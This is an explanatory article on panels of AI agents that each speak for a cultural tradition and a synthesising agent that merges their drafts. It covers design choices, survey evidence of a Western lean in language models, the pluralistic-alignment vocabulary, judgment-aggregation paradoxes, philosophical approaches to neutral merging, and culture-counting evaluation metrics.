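# Panels of culture-specific AI agents that combine several intellectual traditions

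## How a panel of cultural agents answers a question

A panel of cultural agents is an AI system in which several instances of a language model answer the same question, each from a different cultural viewpoint, and another instance merges their answers into one. Researchers have built such systems since about 2024, largely because a single model tends to answer questions about values much as people in rich Western countries would. Supporters hope a panel will give a more balanced answer. Critics suspect that the agents will rely on stereotypes, or that the merged answer will mention traditions without using their ideas.

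A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and task. A persona prompt is the written instruction that tells an agent whom or which tradition to speak for, and the backbone model is the language model the agent runs on. Several agents can share one backbone, in which case they differ only in their instructions and in any material the designers supply. A cultural agent is an agent with a cultural viewpoint, and the synthesising agent is the one that merges the drafts. A tradition is a body of texts, practices and continuing argument, such as Confucian or Islamic thought. It is not the same as a country or a population. A survey of Jordanians, for example, records what Jordanians think, which may differ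 from what Islamic jurists have written.

### One question, step by step

*WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2025) contains 175 open-ended questions on which people from different cultures might reasonably differ, such as "Is it ever justifiable to sacrifice individual rights for the greater good of society?"

Suppose a panel has three cultural agents (Islamic, Western liberal and African communitarian) and a synthesising agent. A coordinating program sends each cultural agent the question, its persona prompt and, usually, a word limit. At this stage, the agents write without seeing each other's drafts. The drafts below are invented examples of what a designer would hope for, with reasons that a reader could dispute.

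| Cultural agent | Invented draft |
|---|---|
| Islamic | Yes, under strict conditions. The law exists to protect religion, life, reason, lineage and property, and a public need can outweigh a private claim. Al-Ghazali discussed an enemy who advances behind captives. Defenders may attack at the captives' cost only if the danger is certain, threatens the whole community and leaves no other way out. A vague benefit to the majority falls far short of that. |
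| Western liberal | Sometimes, but a net gain in welfare is not enough. A right protects a person from serving as a mere means to other people's benefit. If any large enough benefit could defeat it, it would protect nobody when it mattered. A quarantine can pass the test because it is temporary, binds everyone alike, and leaves people free to challenge it in court. |
| African communitarian | The question sets the person against society, and Ubuntu thought doubts that picture, since people become full persons through their relations with others. They therefore owe one another real sacrifices. Yet the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye held that community does not make up the whole of a person, who keeps a capacity to judge and choose. A fair decision needs a discussion in which the person who bears the cost takes part. |

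Some panels merge the drafts at this point. Others first have each agent read the other drafts and revise its own. The Western liberal agent might then adopt the condition of certainty from the Islamic draft, because its own quarantine example left open how sure the officials must be. The African agent might keep its objection to the way the question is framed and add a case. This revision can improve a draft, but it can also make the drafts more alike.

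The synthesising agent then receives the question, the latest drafts and an instruction on how to combine them. Its output, again invented, might read:

> This is sometimes legitimate, but the conditions are demanding. Officials should be close to certain of the danger, it should threaten the whole community, and no milder measure should be enough. Islamic jurists worked out conditions like these for cases of public necessity. Liberal thinkers add that the measure should be temporary, apply to everyone equally and be open to challenge in court. Many African philosophers would question the starting point. They would say that people owe sacrifices to those who helped make them who they are, and that a sacrifice becomes legitimate through a discussion that includes the person who bears it. A quarantine that passed every legal test could satisfy a liberal but still be wrong on this view if officials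 imposed it without hearing anyone.

The user normally sees only this final answer. A reader who also had the drafts could trace each condition in the answer to one of them and see that it preserves a disagreement between them. If the synthesising agent had written that all cultures value both the individual and the community, the answer would still have sounded inclusive, but the three drafts would have contributed nothing to it.

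### Design choices

Designers differ over where an agent's cultural material comes from. In the simplest version, it comes from the persona prompt and whatever the backbone learned in training. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) built their agents this way in *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*. Their Islamic agent's prompt tells the model to refer, in ethical discussions, to "the Quran, Hadith, and scholars like Al-Ghazali", and the model has to recall from training what al-Ghazali wrote. Other agents use a search program that finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. In *CULTUREMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) found agents of this kind retrieving recipes, poetry and medical text, most often for translation. A designer can also train a separate model for each viewpoint. *Overton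 Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system of this sort, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with several community-specific models and merges their output with a summary model. The same paper replaces the panel with a single small model trained to set out several perspectives.

How an agent is built affects what can go wrong on the question about rights. A prompt-only Islamic agent may misstate al-Ghazali's conditions or omit them. A retrieval-fed agent can retrieve the passage, but someone has to decide which jurists to include in the library. A designer who trains a model has to make the same decision about the training texts.

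Panels also differ in whether their agents communicate. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues had theirs write in parallel, with no debate. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two rounds. Five agents first answer alone, then each reads the other four answers and revises its own under a strategy called "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences". The second-round prompt requires every agent to end with a summary of the actions and examples it shares with the other cultures. A summary model merges the results without voting or ranking. If the revised drafts in such a system agree more than the first ones did, the instruction to summarize common ground is an obvious reason, so the agreement is weak evidence that the traditions converge.

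Both of these systems ran all their agents on one backbone model at a time. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues used GPT-4o because their software framework fully supported only OpenAI's models. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-4o, Mistral-Large and Qwen3-8b, but did not mix them within a panel. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models consistently prioritised individualistic values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as "Harmony". A shared backbone could carry one of these orderings into every draft regardless of the persona prompts, which is some reason to mix models. But mixing also makes differences between drafts harder to interpret, since they may come from one model being more capable or more verbose than the other.

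Designers must also decide what each agent represents, and existing designs differ. Tan and colleagues use imaginary individuals, including a 29-year-old urban planner in Amsterdam who cycles to work and a 30-year-old woman in Nairobi who runs community health programmes. Each persona also has a short list of values, such as Ubuntu or filial piety. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues use broad categories that mix regions with a religion: Western, Eastern, Islamic, African, Latin American, Indigenous, South Asian and "Others". These categories overlap, so a Muslim philosopher in Senegal or Lahore fits at least two of them. Agents could also represent countries, or schools of thought such as Kantian ethics.

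What an agent represents determines what could show it to be wrong. Survey results can contradict an agent that represents Jordan. An agent that represents Islamic jurisprudence can misstate the jurists' views, although the jurists also disagree with one another. If an agent plays an invented urban planner in Amsterdam and sounds plausible, it is much harder to say what would count as an error.

### Why people build panels

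In their survey, Chakraborty and colleagues found two recurring motives for using agent systems in cultural work: getting culturally diverse interactions and output, and dividing a complicated job among specialised parts. A prompt-only panel also costs less because it needs no training run. The wish for diversity rests on evidence about how single models answer when nobody specifies a culture.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study. Its 2024 journal version includes results for models up to GPT-4o. The study uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to ten questions from large international surveys, about topics such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression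 values (tolerance of diversity, gender equality, environmental protection). The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers told five GPT models to answer as "an average human being" and placed their answers on the map beside those of 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

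Later work has tested whether this holds beyond OpenAI's models of that period. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a different questionnaire, based on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, and compared their answers with those of six countries. Five models came closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, and Mistral Large resembled none of the six. With so few countries compared, "closest to the United States" is a loose description. The DeepSeek result is also hard to reconcile with the contrast that Kan and colleagues found between Chinese and Western models, though the two studies used different measures.

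Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese models. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map, which agrees with Tao and colleagues, but only broadly. The exact positions were unstable. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. For 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that the researchers could score, random variation and wording together shifted answers by more than the average spread between models. The researchers asked every question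 in English, which may itself make the answers more Western.

The lean is therefore well supported as a general tendency of models answering survey questions in English, but the evidence does not support a claim as specific as "this model thinks like a Finn." Open-ended answers show a similar pattern. In WorldView-Bench, references to Western culture outnumbered those to other named cultures even in the output of Fanar, a model developed in Qatar. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) infers from the literature that if models default to a secular and rationalist profile, their answers may leave out religious considerations without making any false statement a user could object to. On the question about rights, a single model could give a competent liberal answer without mentioning the juristic idea of public necessity.

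### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Papers on cultural AI often use "reducing bias" to describe different aims. One aim is cultural alignment, which is how closely an agent's answers match those of people in the culture it represents. If Jordanians divide over the question about rights, a well-aligned agent reproduces that division, whatever anyone thinks of the majority view. To improve alignment, Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as a person born and living in a named country. With GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance from the real country from 2.42 to 1.57 map units. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland, the country the model had originally resembled most, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

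The wording of the instruction affects how closely a model's answers match those of a real population. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of mentioning a country in prompts to four newer models: stating that the user comes from there, asking the model to answer as a person from there (role-play), and asking it to predict what such a person would answer. With GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, stating the user's country moved the answers 0.007 closer to real survey responses, role-play 0.031 and prediction 0.073. Prediction also did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but had no advantage over role-play with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most panels rely on role-play, which was not the best way to match a population for three of these four models. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) distinguishes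 placing a society correctly at one date from following how its values change.

Tan and colleagues instead aim for an answer with no cultural slant. In one of their examples, about food, single models suggested hotpot or roast chicken, which points to a particular part of the world. The panel's answer also included mansaf, a Jordanian dish, and ugali, an East African one. Their scoring scheme counts an answer as having "no bias" if it has either no cultural content or content from many places. The difference may be harmless for food. For the question about rights, removing everything culturally specific could leave only the advice to balance competing values, which is uncontroversial but too vague to use.

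Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues aim instead to bring several traditions into one answer. Their panel follows multiplexity, a framework with roots in Islamic thought that accepts several ways of knowing side by side. An answer can present the traditions and leave the reader to judge, or it can combine them into a single position. The invented answer about quarantine does some of both. An answer that brings traditions together need not match the opinions of any country, while an agent that reproduced Jordanian opinion perfectly would be slanted by design, so a high score on one aim is not evidence of success at another.

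Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, supply the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. They describe three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one response that draws them together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
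- **Steerable pluralism** means that a model can faithfully take up a particular perspective on request, such as a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of that population would answer yes, so does the model, in about 70 of 100 attempts.

Each approach has a weakness that its proponents acknowledge. A badly drawn Overton window produces false balance, giving a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Steering by a broad label can hide the differences among the people it covers. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose chatbot.

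*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the cultural alignment of models as steerable pluralism, which fits the aim of answering as a given country would. Distributional pluralism also applies when the aim is to reflect the full spread of opinion in a country. The aim of answering without a slant does not clearly match any of the three types of pluralism, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that pluralism can ever be completely neutral.

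A panel that combines traditions depends on two of these properties. Its cultural agents must be steerable, or their drafts will express one view in different styles, and its final answer is supposed to be Overton-pluralistic. The list of agents effectively sets the Overton window, because a view for which nobody wrote a persona prompt has little chance of reaching the answer. Distributional pluralism is usually absent. If a panel gives each of three traditions a paragraph, the space doesn't reflect how many adherents each tradition has or how divided they are on the question.

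## The arguments for separate agents and the problem of merging their views

The case for a panel rests on five claims:

1. A single model's answer leans towards one culture.
2. The same model has still learned enough about other traditions to speak from them.
3. Separate drafts bring out more of that knowledge than one prompt asking for many views.
4. The synthesising agent keeps what matters in the drafts.
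5. The merged answer serves readers better than a single model's answer would.

The case for separate agents depends on all five claims being true. If the model has learned little about a tradition, a separate agent has little to draw on, and if merging removes the differences between the drafts, writing them separately was wasted effort. If each claim has a four-in-five chance of being true and the claims are independent, the whole case has only about a one-in-three chance of being true.

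### From a single answer to separate drafts

Survey studies support the claim that single answers lean towards rich Western countries, at least when the questions are in English and name no culture. One objection is that users can correct the lean by asking. Tao and colleagues moved GPT-4o most of the way to Jordan on their map by naming the country. But the default answer still matters, because a student who has never come across the juristic idea of public necessity will not know to ask about it. A harder objection to answer is that a lean need not be a fault. If the liberal argument about quarantines is the best one available, there is nothing wrong with giving it most of the space. Calling the lean a bias requires some idea of what an unbiased answer would look like.

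The case for separate agents also assumes that the model knows other traditions well. This is compatible with the complaint about its Western lean if the model has that knowledge but draws on Western ideas by default. A persona prompt can change what the model draws on, but it cannot supply missing knowledge. In the WorldView-Bench paper, Mushtaq and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that give some reason to doubt that models know enough. One found that models made about 1.5 times as many errors in recalling facts about sub-Saharan Africa as about North America. The other found better factual accuracy for Western subjects even when the questions were in non-Western languages. Both studies tested models that are now old, and recalling facts about a region is a different skill from reasoning within its philosophy. Still, they suggest that the gaps are largest for some of the traditions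 that panels are supposed to help. Oral traditions are harder still, because they reach a model mostly through what other people wrote about them. The usual reply is to give the agent a library to search. According to the WorldView-Bench paper, this narrows the regional gaps but does not close them.

Even if a model knows several traditions, one prompt might be enough to bring that knowledge out. A designer could ask a single model for an answer covering Islamic, liberal and African views, which takes one call to the model instead of four. Separate drafting has two advantages. First, it guarantees each tradition a place at the drafting stage. In the multiplex system built by Mushtaq and colleagues, for example, the task template requires every cultural agent to write a set number of words before the synthesising agent starts. Second, it prevents anchoring, in which the first view on the page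 sets the terms for the rest. Each word a language model writes depends on the text before it, so if a liberal paragraph about rights comes first, the African paragraph after it may turn into a comment on rights. An agent given only the question can start somewhere else, as the invented Ubuntu draft did when it questioned the contrast between person and society.

Using separate agents cannot add knowledge that the backbone model lacks. Three agents on one backbone also share its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. Anchoring can return when the drafts are merged, because the synthesising agent also reads them in some order.

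Mushtaq and colleagues compared a single prompt with a panel of agents. With GPT-4o, the single prompt scored 28 per cent and the panel 98 per cent on their measure of how evenly an answer refers to different cultures. However, the prompts also differed in content. The single prompt explained the principles of multiplexity and asked the model to act as a critical social scientist, while the panel's prompts gave each culture its own description and word allowance. A single model given all eight descriptions and told to write fifty words on each might have scored about as well. Without that comparison, the result is good evidence that telling a system to cover eight cultures works, but weak evidence that separate agents are necessary.

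### What "balanced" can mean

Supporters of panels often promise a balanced answer, but "balanced" has several meanings, which can require quite different answers. WorldView-Bench includes the question "Should artifacts taken during colonial eras be returned to their countries of origin?" Suppose a panel with the eight categories used by Mushtaq and colleagues has 400 words to answer it.

| Meaning of "balanced" | What the 400 words would contain |
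|---|---|
| Equal space | Fifty words for each category, including fifty for "Others" |
| Space by population | Mostly Eastern and South Asian views, with a line or two for Indigenous ones |
| Every reasonable view present | The cases for returning everything, for returning only what was looted, for loans or shared ownership, and for leaving objects where they are |
| Weight by relevance | Mostly the views of communities that lost objects and museums that hold them |
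| Weight by strength of argument | Mostly the position with the best reasons, with a reply to its main rival |

The Indigenous share varies most. Many disputed objects came from Indigenous communities, so weighting by relevance would give these communities a large part of the answer, while weighting by population would almost remove them. The third row does not divide the space by culture. Curators in Lagos and London might both favour long-term loans, while two curators in London might disagree.

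Mushtaq and colleagues chose equal space. They consider an output precisely multicultural if each of the eight categories gets 12.5 per cent of the cultural references. A program can count this, but the result depends on how the designer drew the categories. Splitting "Eastern" into Chinese and Japanese, for example, would raise East Asia's share from one-eighth to two-ninths. Allocating space by population has a similar problem, since the categories overlap and some people would be counted twice.

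Equal space is also a poor target for some questions. Mushtaq and colleagues applied it to all 47 of their questions, including five on mathematics and five on optimisation. Yet they prompted the Islamic agent to avoid direct cultural references on technical subjects unless relevant, and an agent that followed this instruction strictly would make equal space harder to achieve.

An answer could also reach 12.5 per cent for every category and leave out a serious position. It might give reasons from eight traditions for returning the artifacts without discussing objects that museums bought fairly or who would look after the returned ones. That answer is one-sided under Overton pluralism, the standard that every reasonable answer should appear. For contested moral questions, this standard seems to suit a panel's purpose better than equal space does, with relevance deciding how much room each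 position gets. Equal space makes more sense in a course on comparative ethics, where the traditions themselves are the subject. A reader who must decide would want positions weighted by strength of argument, but this requires the synthesising agent to judge the arguments, and traditions may disagree about how to do that.

### Merging as a problem of collective judgement

A synthesising agent has to turn several sets of views into one, as courts and committees do. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that this can go wrong even when every member reasons perfectly. They took the problem from legal scholars, who had noticed it in courts with several judges.

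Suppose three agents assess a quarantine. They all accept that it was legitimate only if the danger to the community was close to certain (A) and the people confined had a fair hearing (B), but they disagree about whether these conditions were met.

| | A: danger close to certain | B: fair hearing | Legitimate (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
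| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row except the last is consistent. A majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The panel would find the quarantine legitimate if it voted on the conditions and drew the conclusion from the results, but not if it voted on the conclusion directly.

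In a committee with recorded votes, somebody would notice the conflict. A synthesising agent usually works from prose drafts, which may never state an agent's view of A or B outright, and it writes prose in turn. It might write that the traditions broadly agree the danger was real and the residents had a hearing, though many remain cautious about the quarantine. This sounds balanced, but if both conditions held, the agents' shared rule leaves no reason for caution. A reader also cannot tell that only one agent accepted both conditions. The synthesising agent could also reach a firm verdict by either voting procedure without indicating that the other would have reversed it.

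With more conditions, a majority can accept every condition even though everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but two of the three accept each condition. A synthesising agent that reasoned from widely shared premises could therefore recommend something that every cultural agent had rejected. The inconsistency can also appear across separate answers in a conversation, if a user asks about the danger on one day, the hearing on the next and the quarantine a week later.

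List and Pettit proved that no voting rule meeting three fairly modest conditions can guarantee a set of group judgements that takes a side on each proposition, contains no contradiction, and includes whatever follows from the judgements in it. The rule must work for any combination of individually rational views, count every agent equally, and treat every proposition in the same way. The proof for three agents uses the table, where A, B and "not both A and B" each have exactly two supporters. A rule that meets the conditions must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, its rejection of "not both A and B" commits it to "both A and B", and that implies A, which it has rejected.

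Real groups get around this problem by giving something up, and most of the methods that List and Pettit discuss have a counterpart in panel design. Members can talk until their views converge. A discussion round between agents may do the same, but it risks removing the differences that justified the panel. A group can also put one member in charge, as companies do with their directors. A synthesising agent that is free to decide the panel's answer has similar authority, but the cultural agents cannot challenge it as shareholders can challenge directors.

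The panel could also settle certain propositions first and derive the rest from them. In this case it would accept A and B, and therefore the quarantine. But someone has to choose which propositions come first, and people reason in different directions. An agent that starts out convinced that the quarantine was an outrage may infer that the hearing cannot have been fair.

Finally, a panel can endorse only statements with very wide support. With three linked propositions, it avoids contradiction if it endorses only statements that more than two-thirds of the agents accept. Fewer than a third of the agents then reject any endorsed statement, so at least one agent accepts them all, and the statements are consistent because that agent's views are. A panel of three would need unanimity, and in the quarantine case it would endorse nothing. A synthesising agent that looks for points everyone accepts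 is similarly limited, which may be one reason merged answers drift towards remarks such as "all cultures value both the individual and the community".

The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements, whereas degrees of confidence can be averaged without contradiction. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the averages are two-thirds for A, two-thirds for B and one-third for both together, which are consistent as probabilities. A hedged answer could therefore be coherent. But these numbers are the shares of the three drafts that said yes, and a reader might mistake them for the chance that the danger was real.

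A panel can avoid the dilemma by reporting each agent's position, for example that one accepts both conditions, another doubts the one about the hearing, and a third doubts the one about the danger. The theorem does not apply to such a report, because it is not a collective judgement. The reader gets no verdict, since the panel presents the views rather than deciding between them. For most questions about values, that would be a poor reason to object, because the aim was to show the range of views.

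The example also assumes that the agents agree on the test for a legitimate quarantine. But an Islamic jurist, a liberal and a communitarian may each apply a different test, in which case they have no common list of propositions to vote on. The synthesising agent then has to decide what the disagreement is about before it merges the drafts.

### Is there a neutral way to merge?

Mushtaq and colleagues tell their synthesising agent to follow the rules of multiplexity. The Turkish sociologist Recep Şentürk, in *Unity in Multiplexity*, presents this philosophy as a way of accepting diversity without relativism. He argues that existence, knowledge, method, meaning and truth all have several levels, and that reducing them to one level is a mistake. His main example is the relation between Islamic law and Sufism, Islam's mystical tradition. Law aims at justice through reciprocity, so a wronged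 person may claim what is due, while under Sufism, which aims at love, that person should forgive. Law depends on objective knowledge, and Sufism on knowledge gained through inner experience. Ottoman scholars could accept both, because forgiveness belongs to a higher level than the legal claim and does not make that claim illegitimate.

This is where the "both-and" thinking that Mushtaq and colleagues ask their models to use comes from. In their version, being has physical, metaphysical and divine levels, and knowledge can come from observation, reason, intuition and revelation. In *Multiplexity*, Şentürk traces the idea to the *marātib al-'ulūm*, or levels of the sciences, in Islamic scholarship, where prominent scholars mastered several disciplines and used the proper method of each. Şentürk (2001) had earlier criticised modern science on similar grounds, arguing that if only one kind of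 knowledge can be legitimate, variation counts as deviance and an intellectual contest becomes a political one.

Şentürk also applies the philosophy to politics. He calls a civilisation open if it recognises that others have a right to exist alongside it, and closed if it tries to assimilate them. His model of openness is the Ottoman Empire, where Jewish, Orthodox and Armenian communities applied their own civil and personal law, though he grants that some of the empire's practices look discriminatory by modern standards. He finds the legal basis for this openness in Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century jurist who held that every human being is inviolable simply for being human. Some jurists of other schools made inviolability depend on faith or a treaty, so Şentürk is defending one side of an argument within Islam. He also reports that classical jurists thought all legal systems shared a few core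 principles, such as the protection of life, property and religion, and could differ on the rest.

Multiplexity works best when two views answer different questions, such as whether a person has a right to compensation and whether they would do better to waive it. It helps less when two drafts disagree on the same level, for example about whether a hearing was fair. Şentürk recommends using many-valued logic, which allows for grey areas between right and wrong, alongside ordinary logic. This helps with borderline cases, but officials must still either lift a quarantine or keep it. The Ottoman example supports printing the drafts side by side at least as much as merging them, because the empire let several communities keep their own laws under one state instead of blending those laws into one code.

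Multiplexity is not neutral either. A materialist denies that there is a divine level of being, so a synthesising agent that treats materialism as a view about "the physical level" already assumes that materialism is false. Şentürk openly presents the framework as an achievement of Islamic thought from which others can learn.

*Cultural Centrisms and Intercultural Polylogues in Philosophy* (2007), by the Austrian philosopher Franz Martin Wimmer, starts from the problem that everyone has to interpret other people's thought with their own concepts. Everyone is therefore a centre, and Wimmer describes four kinds of centrism. In the first, centres think they have the truth and must spread it. In the second, they expect outsiders to come to them, an attitude Wimmer finds in classical Confucianism. In the third, many centres tolerate each other but expect to learn nothing from each other. Wimmer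 prefers the fourth, tentative centrism, in which participants are convinced that they are right but treat their views as provisional and respond to argument.

The resulting exchange is a polylogue, a discussion of one problem among many traditions in which each can influence every other. With four traditions, there are six two-way connections. Wimmer therefore advises against expecting a philosophical theory to be well founded if all its authors come from one cultural tradition. He thinks ideas are more likely to be sound if similar ones have developed in several traditions.

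A panel whose agents write in parallel and never see each other's drafts resembles the third arrangement, many centres side by side. The panel built by Tan and colleagues, in which each of five agents reads the other four, is structured like a polylogue. But Wimmer distinguishes convincing people from persuading or manipulating them, and only convincing counts as polylogue. An agent that moves towards the others' views because its prompt asks for common ground has not been given a reason to adopt them. The argument from overlap also fails when all the agents run on the same underlying model, because similar ideas in their drafts may come from that model.

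Wimmer's rule also applies to the people who build these systems. When preparing WorldView-Bench, Mushtaq and colleagues had a language model check the questions against five frameworks from Western philosophy: Socratic questioning, Habermas's ideal speech situation, Gadamer's fusion of horizons, Foucault's account of power and knowledge, and Rawls's veil of ignorance. Wimmer uses Gadamer as an example of Eurocentrism because Gadamer held that the concept of philosophy did not yet apply to the great answers of East Asia and India.

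Another approach is to look for shared conclusions rather than a shared philosophy. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that a democracy can be stable even when its citizens hold incompatible views about the meaning of life, because they can support the same political principles for different reasons. In his main example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill supports them as part of a wider liberal philosophy, and a third citizen thinks the political values are sufficient on their own.

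Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might tolerate each other while neither could win, but both thought that a ruler should suppress heresy, so toleration would have ended once one side was strong enough to suppress the other. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep supporting the principle even if that group became dominant. This distinction is useful for checking a merged answer. If the synthesising agent writes that all the traditions support freedom of conscience, each tradition's draft should contain a reason for it that does not depend on being in the minority.

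Rawls, however, meant his idea only for the main institutions of a constitutional democracy, and he thought that any workable principles for them would have to be liberal in some sense. He did not offer the idea as a way to decide whether to put work before personal life, which is the subject of another WorldView-Bench question. He also wanted citizens to settle political questions with shared methods and uncontroversial knowledge, so a synthesising agent that followed this rule would leave out many of the religious and metaphysical reasons that the cultural agents were meant to supply.

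In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Taylor (1996) extends Rawls's idea to the whole world. He hopes that civilisations could agree on norms of conduct while "disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He sees the language of rights as an obstacle. Many societies have held that killing is wrong, but to say "I have a right to life" is also to treat the protection as a kind of property, which the holder has a part in enforcing and can in principle waive. This way of speaking has Western roots, and so does the philosophy that often goes with it, in which individuals come first and society rests on their consent. Taylor separates the legal form of rights from the philosophy and thinks that both would probably need to change before everyone could accept them.

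The wording of the question about sacrificing individual rights for the greater good therefore biases the discussion before any agent answers. Changing the vocabulary is difficult. Taylor reports that one scholar proposed "human dignity" as the universal value. Another replied that this was also a favourite Western term and suggested the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being, which Taylor thinks may be too vague. A synthesising agent has to make this kind of choice about wording in almost every sentence. Taylor suggests that the traditions agree on conduct while each keeps its own deeper vocabulary. For the quarantine, a merged answer could state one shared norm, such as "do not confine people without hearing them", and then give each tradition's reasons for it.

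Alasdair MacIntyre's work raises doubts about whether even this would be neutral. *Whose Justice?* (MacIntyre 1988) argues that all rationality is the rationality of some tradition. He later applied the point to Confucian and Aristotelian ethics in an essay. *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (Sim 2009) summarises the essay as arguing that the two agree on some virtues but are incommensurable, because each has its own standards of interpretation and explanation. For example, a verse of the Quran can settle a question about captives for an Islamic jurist, while a secular liberal sees it as a fact about what Muslims believe. If the synthesising agent writes that Islamic law permits the measure "for reasons of public necessity", it keeps the part of the argument that a liberal can recognise but drops the source of its authority.

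This objection can be taken too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* defines radical incommensurability as the view that one tradition's questions and answers cannot even be stated meaningfully in another. If that were true, nobody could write the drafts for a general reader, let alone merge them. MacIntyre thought that people could learn a rival tradition almost as a second first language and come to see that it solved problems their own could not. His point is a stronger objection to weighting drafts by strength of argument, which needs a common scale, than to an answer that presents each argument in its own terms and makes clear that the standards differ.

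There is probably no merger that people from every tradition would accept as neutral, but some are fairer than others. A designer can make a merger fairer by shuffling the drafts, removing their cultural labels before the synthesising agent reads them, and publishing the rule for combining them. Without the labels, the agent can't favour a tradition by name, although it can often infer the tradition from the content.

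### Whether readers are better served

A merged answer could satisfy a philosopher and still be of little use to the person who asked. Mushtaq and colleagues assessed their system with GPT-4o, which identified cultural references and rated the tone towards each culture. They treated a neutral tone as a possible sign that the model did not value a culture, so an answer that praises every culture scores well. A student who wants to know whether an argument works also needs to hear what is wrong with it, and in Wimmer's polylogue the participants criticise one another.

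Readers also need different things. A student comparing ethical traditions may benefit from three developed positions, but a nurse deciding whether to break a patient's confidence needs to know what the law and professional rules require, and may find three positions a hindrance. Supporters can reply that the patient may come from one of those traditions, and that a good panel would give the practical answer first. That is reasonable, but the panel would then be selecting material by relevance and no longer giving each tradition equal space.

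Readers who have never read al-Ghazali have the most to learn from the Islamic paragraph, but they are also the least able to notice if an agent gets him wrong. Linking each claim to a passage that readers can check would help, which is a reason to prefer agents that retrieve texts over agents that rely on a persona prompt alone.

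## Tests that count references to each culture

One way to check whether a panel broadens an answer is to count the answer's references to each culture and see how evenly they are spread. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) used such a count in *Towards Inclusive Educational AI* to test their multiplex panel on educational questions. The team later applied the same count and panel to WorldView-Bench, a larger question set. The meaning of a high score depends on the instructions the panel received and on what the count leaves out.

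### The multiplex system

The panel runs on CAMEL, a software framework for building systems of agents. It answers a question in five steps:

1. A coordinator agent, which manages the work, receives the question and forwards it to a task agent.
2. The task agent breaks the job into smaller tasks.
3. The coordinator gives each task to the cultural agent whose persona fits it.
4. The cultural agents write their drafts.
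5. The coordinator passes all the drafts to the synthesising agent, which the researchers call the Multiplex Agent. It merges them under the rules of multiplexity.

The coordinator and the task agent also check the work. If a draft falls short of a set standard or an agent keeps failing, they can reassign the task or create a new agent with a more specialised cultural focus. CAMEL-AI, the framework's developer, documents similar recovery steps, in which the system retries a failed task, replans it or splits it further. A single model answering a single prompt has no such retries, so the panel has an advantage unrelated to culture.

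The task template sets an exact length for the final text, gives every cultural agent the same word allowance, and instructs the Multiplex Agent to synthesize the perspectives in all the drafts. Drafts of equal length and an instruction to combine them all strongly suggest that each culture should get an equal share of the final answer, though the template doesn't specify the shares.

### From references to a score

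GPT-4o reads the finished answer and a list of the eight cultural categories, then returns the references it finds to each category. It looks for implicit references as well as explicit ones, so a sentence about duties to one's ancestors might count even if it names no tradition.

Suppose it finds ten references, of which six are Western, two Islamic and two African. The Perspectives Distribution Score gives each culture its share of the total:

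Pᵢ = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₈)

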